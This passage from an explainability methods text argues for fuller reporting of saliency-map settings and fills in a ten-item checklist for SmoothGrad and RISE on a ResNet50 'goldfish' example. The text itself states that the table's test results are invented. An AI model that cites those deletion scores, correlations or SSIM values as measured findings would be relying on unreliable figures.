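Until a rule for choosing the noise level or the masks has independent support, readers need to know which settings produced a map. Many papers include very little of this information. The appendix of *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists its SmoothGrad settings as 20 samples and $\sigma=0.1$, without a unit. That is 10% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but 0.04% if they run from 0 to 255, which would leave the raw gradient map almost unchanged in many cases.

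The ten-item checklist by Sarpong and Commey covers much more: the question the map is used to answer, the method, and the evidence that the map is sound. It is a proposal, not an agreed standard, and they illustrate it with Integrated Gradients and a method for decision trees. The version below is for SmoothGrad and for RISE with the settings of Petsiuk and colleagues, and its test results are invented.

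| Item | SmoothGrad | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | ResNet50, named weights file; logit for "goldfish" | Same network; probability of "goldfish" |
| 2. Features and display | Pixels; signed average, then absolute value, then largest colour channel; capped at the 99th percentile | Pixels; average masked score subtracted; two-colour scale centred on zero |
| 3. Reference | None | Hidden pixels take ImageNet's average colour |
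| 4. Random changes | Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ = 0.15 for pixel values from 0 to 1, no clipping | 7 × 7 grid, keep probability 0.5, soft edges, random shifts |
| 5. Sampling design | Independent copies | Independent masks |
| 6. Mathematical properties | Estimates the gradient of the blurred score; values don't add up to the score | Estimates the mean score when a pixel is visible, relative to the average; values don't add up to the score |
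| 7. Samples, seeds and variation | 800 copies; seeds 1 to 5; SSIM between runs 0.97 | 8,000 masks; seeds 1 to 5; typical error 0.002 on a map from −0.05 to 0.12 |
| 8. Sanity check | Rank correlation 0.05 after randomising all weights | Rank correlation 0.08 after randomising all weights |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Deletion 0.18; maximum sensitivity 0.6 | Deletion 0.11; maximum sensitivity 0.3 |
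| 10. Known weaknesses | Misses effects that are the same in both directions | Masked images don't resemble training photographs; small details blur together |

Item 2 covers every display step, including clipping, smoothing and recolouring. Item 7 matters most for methods that use random samples. A seed lets others reproduce the map, but only comparing maps from different seeds shows how much of the map depends on the random samples.

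The checklist's ten items don't cover how the researcher chose the settings, so a report could satisfy all of them and still show the most convincing of 20 maps. An eleventh item would fix this, with an entry such as "Noise level fixed at 0.15 before viewing any map; maps at 0.10 and 0.20 in the appendix."
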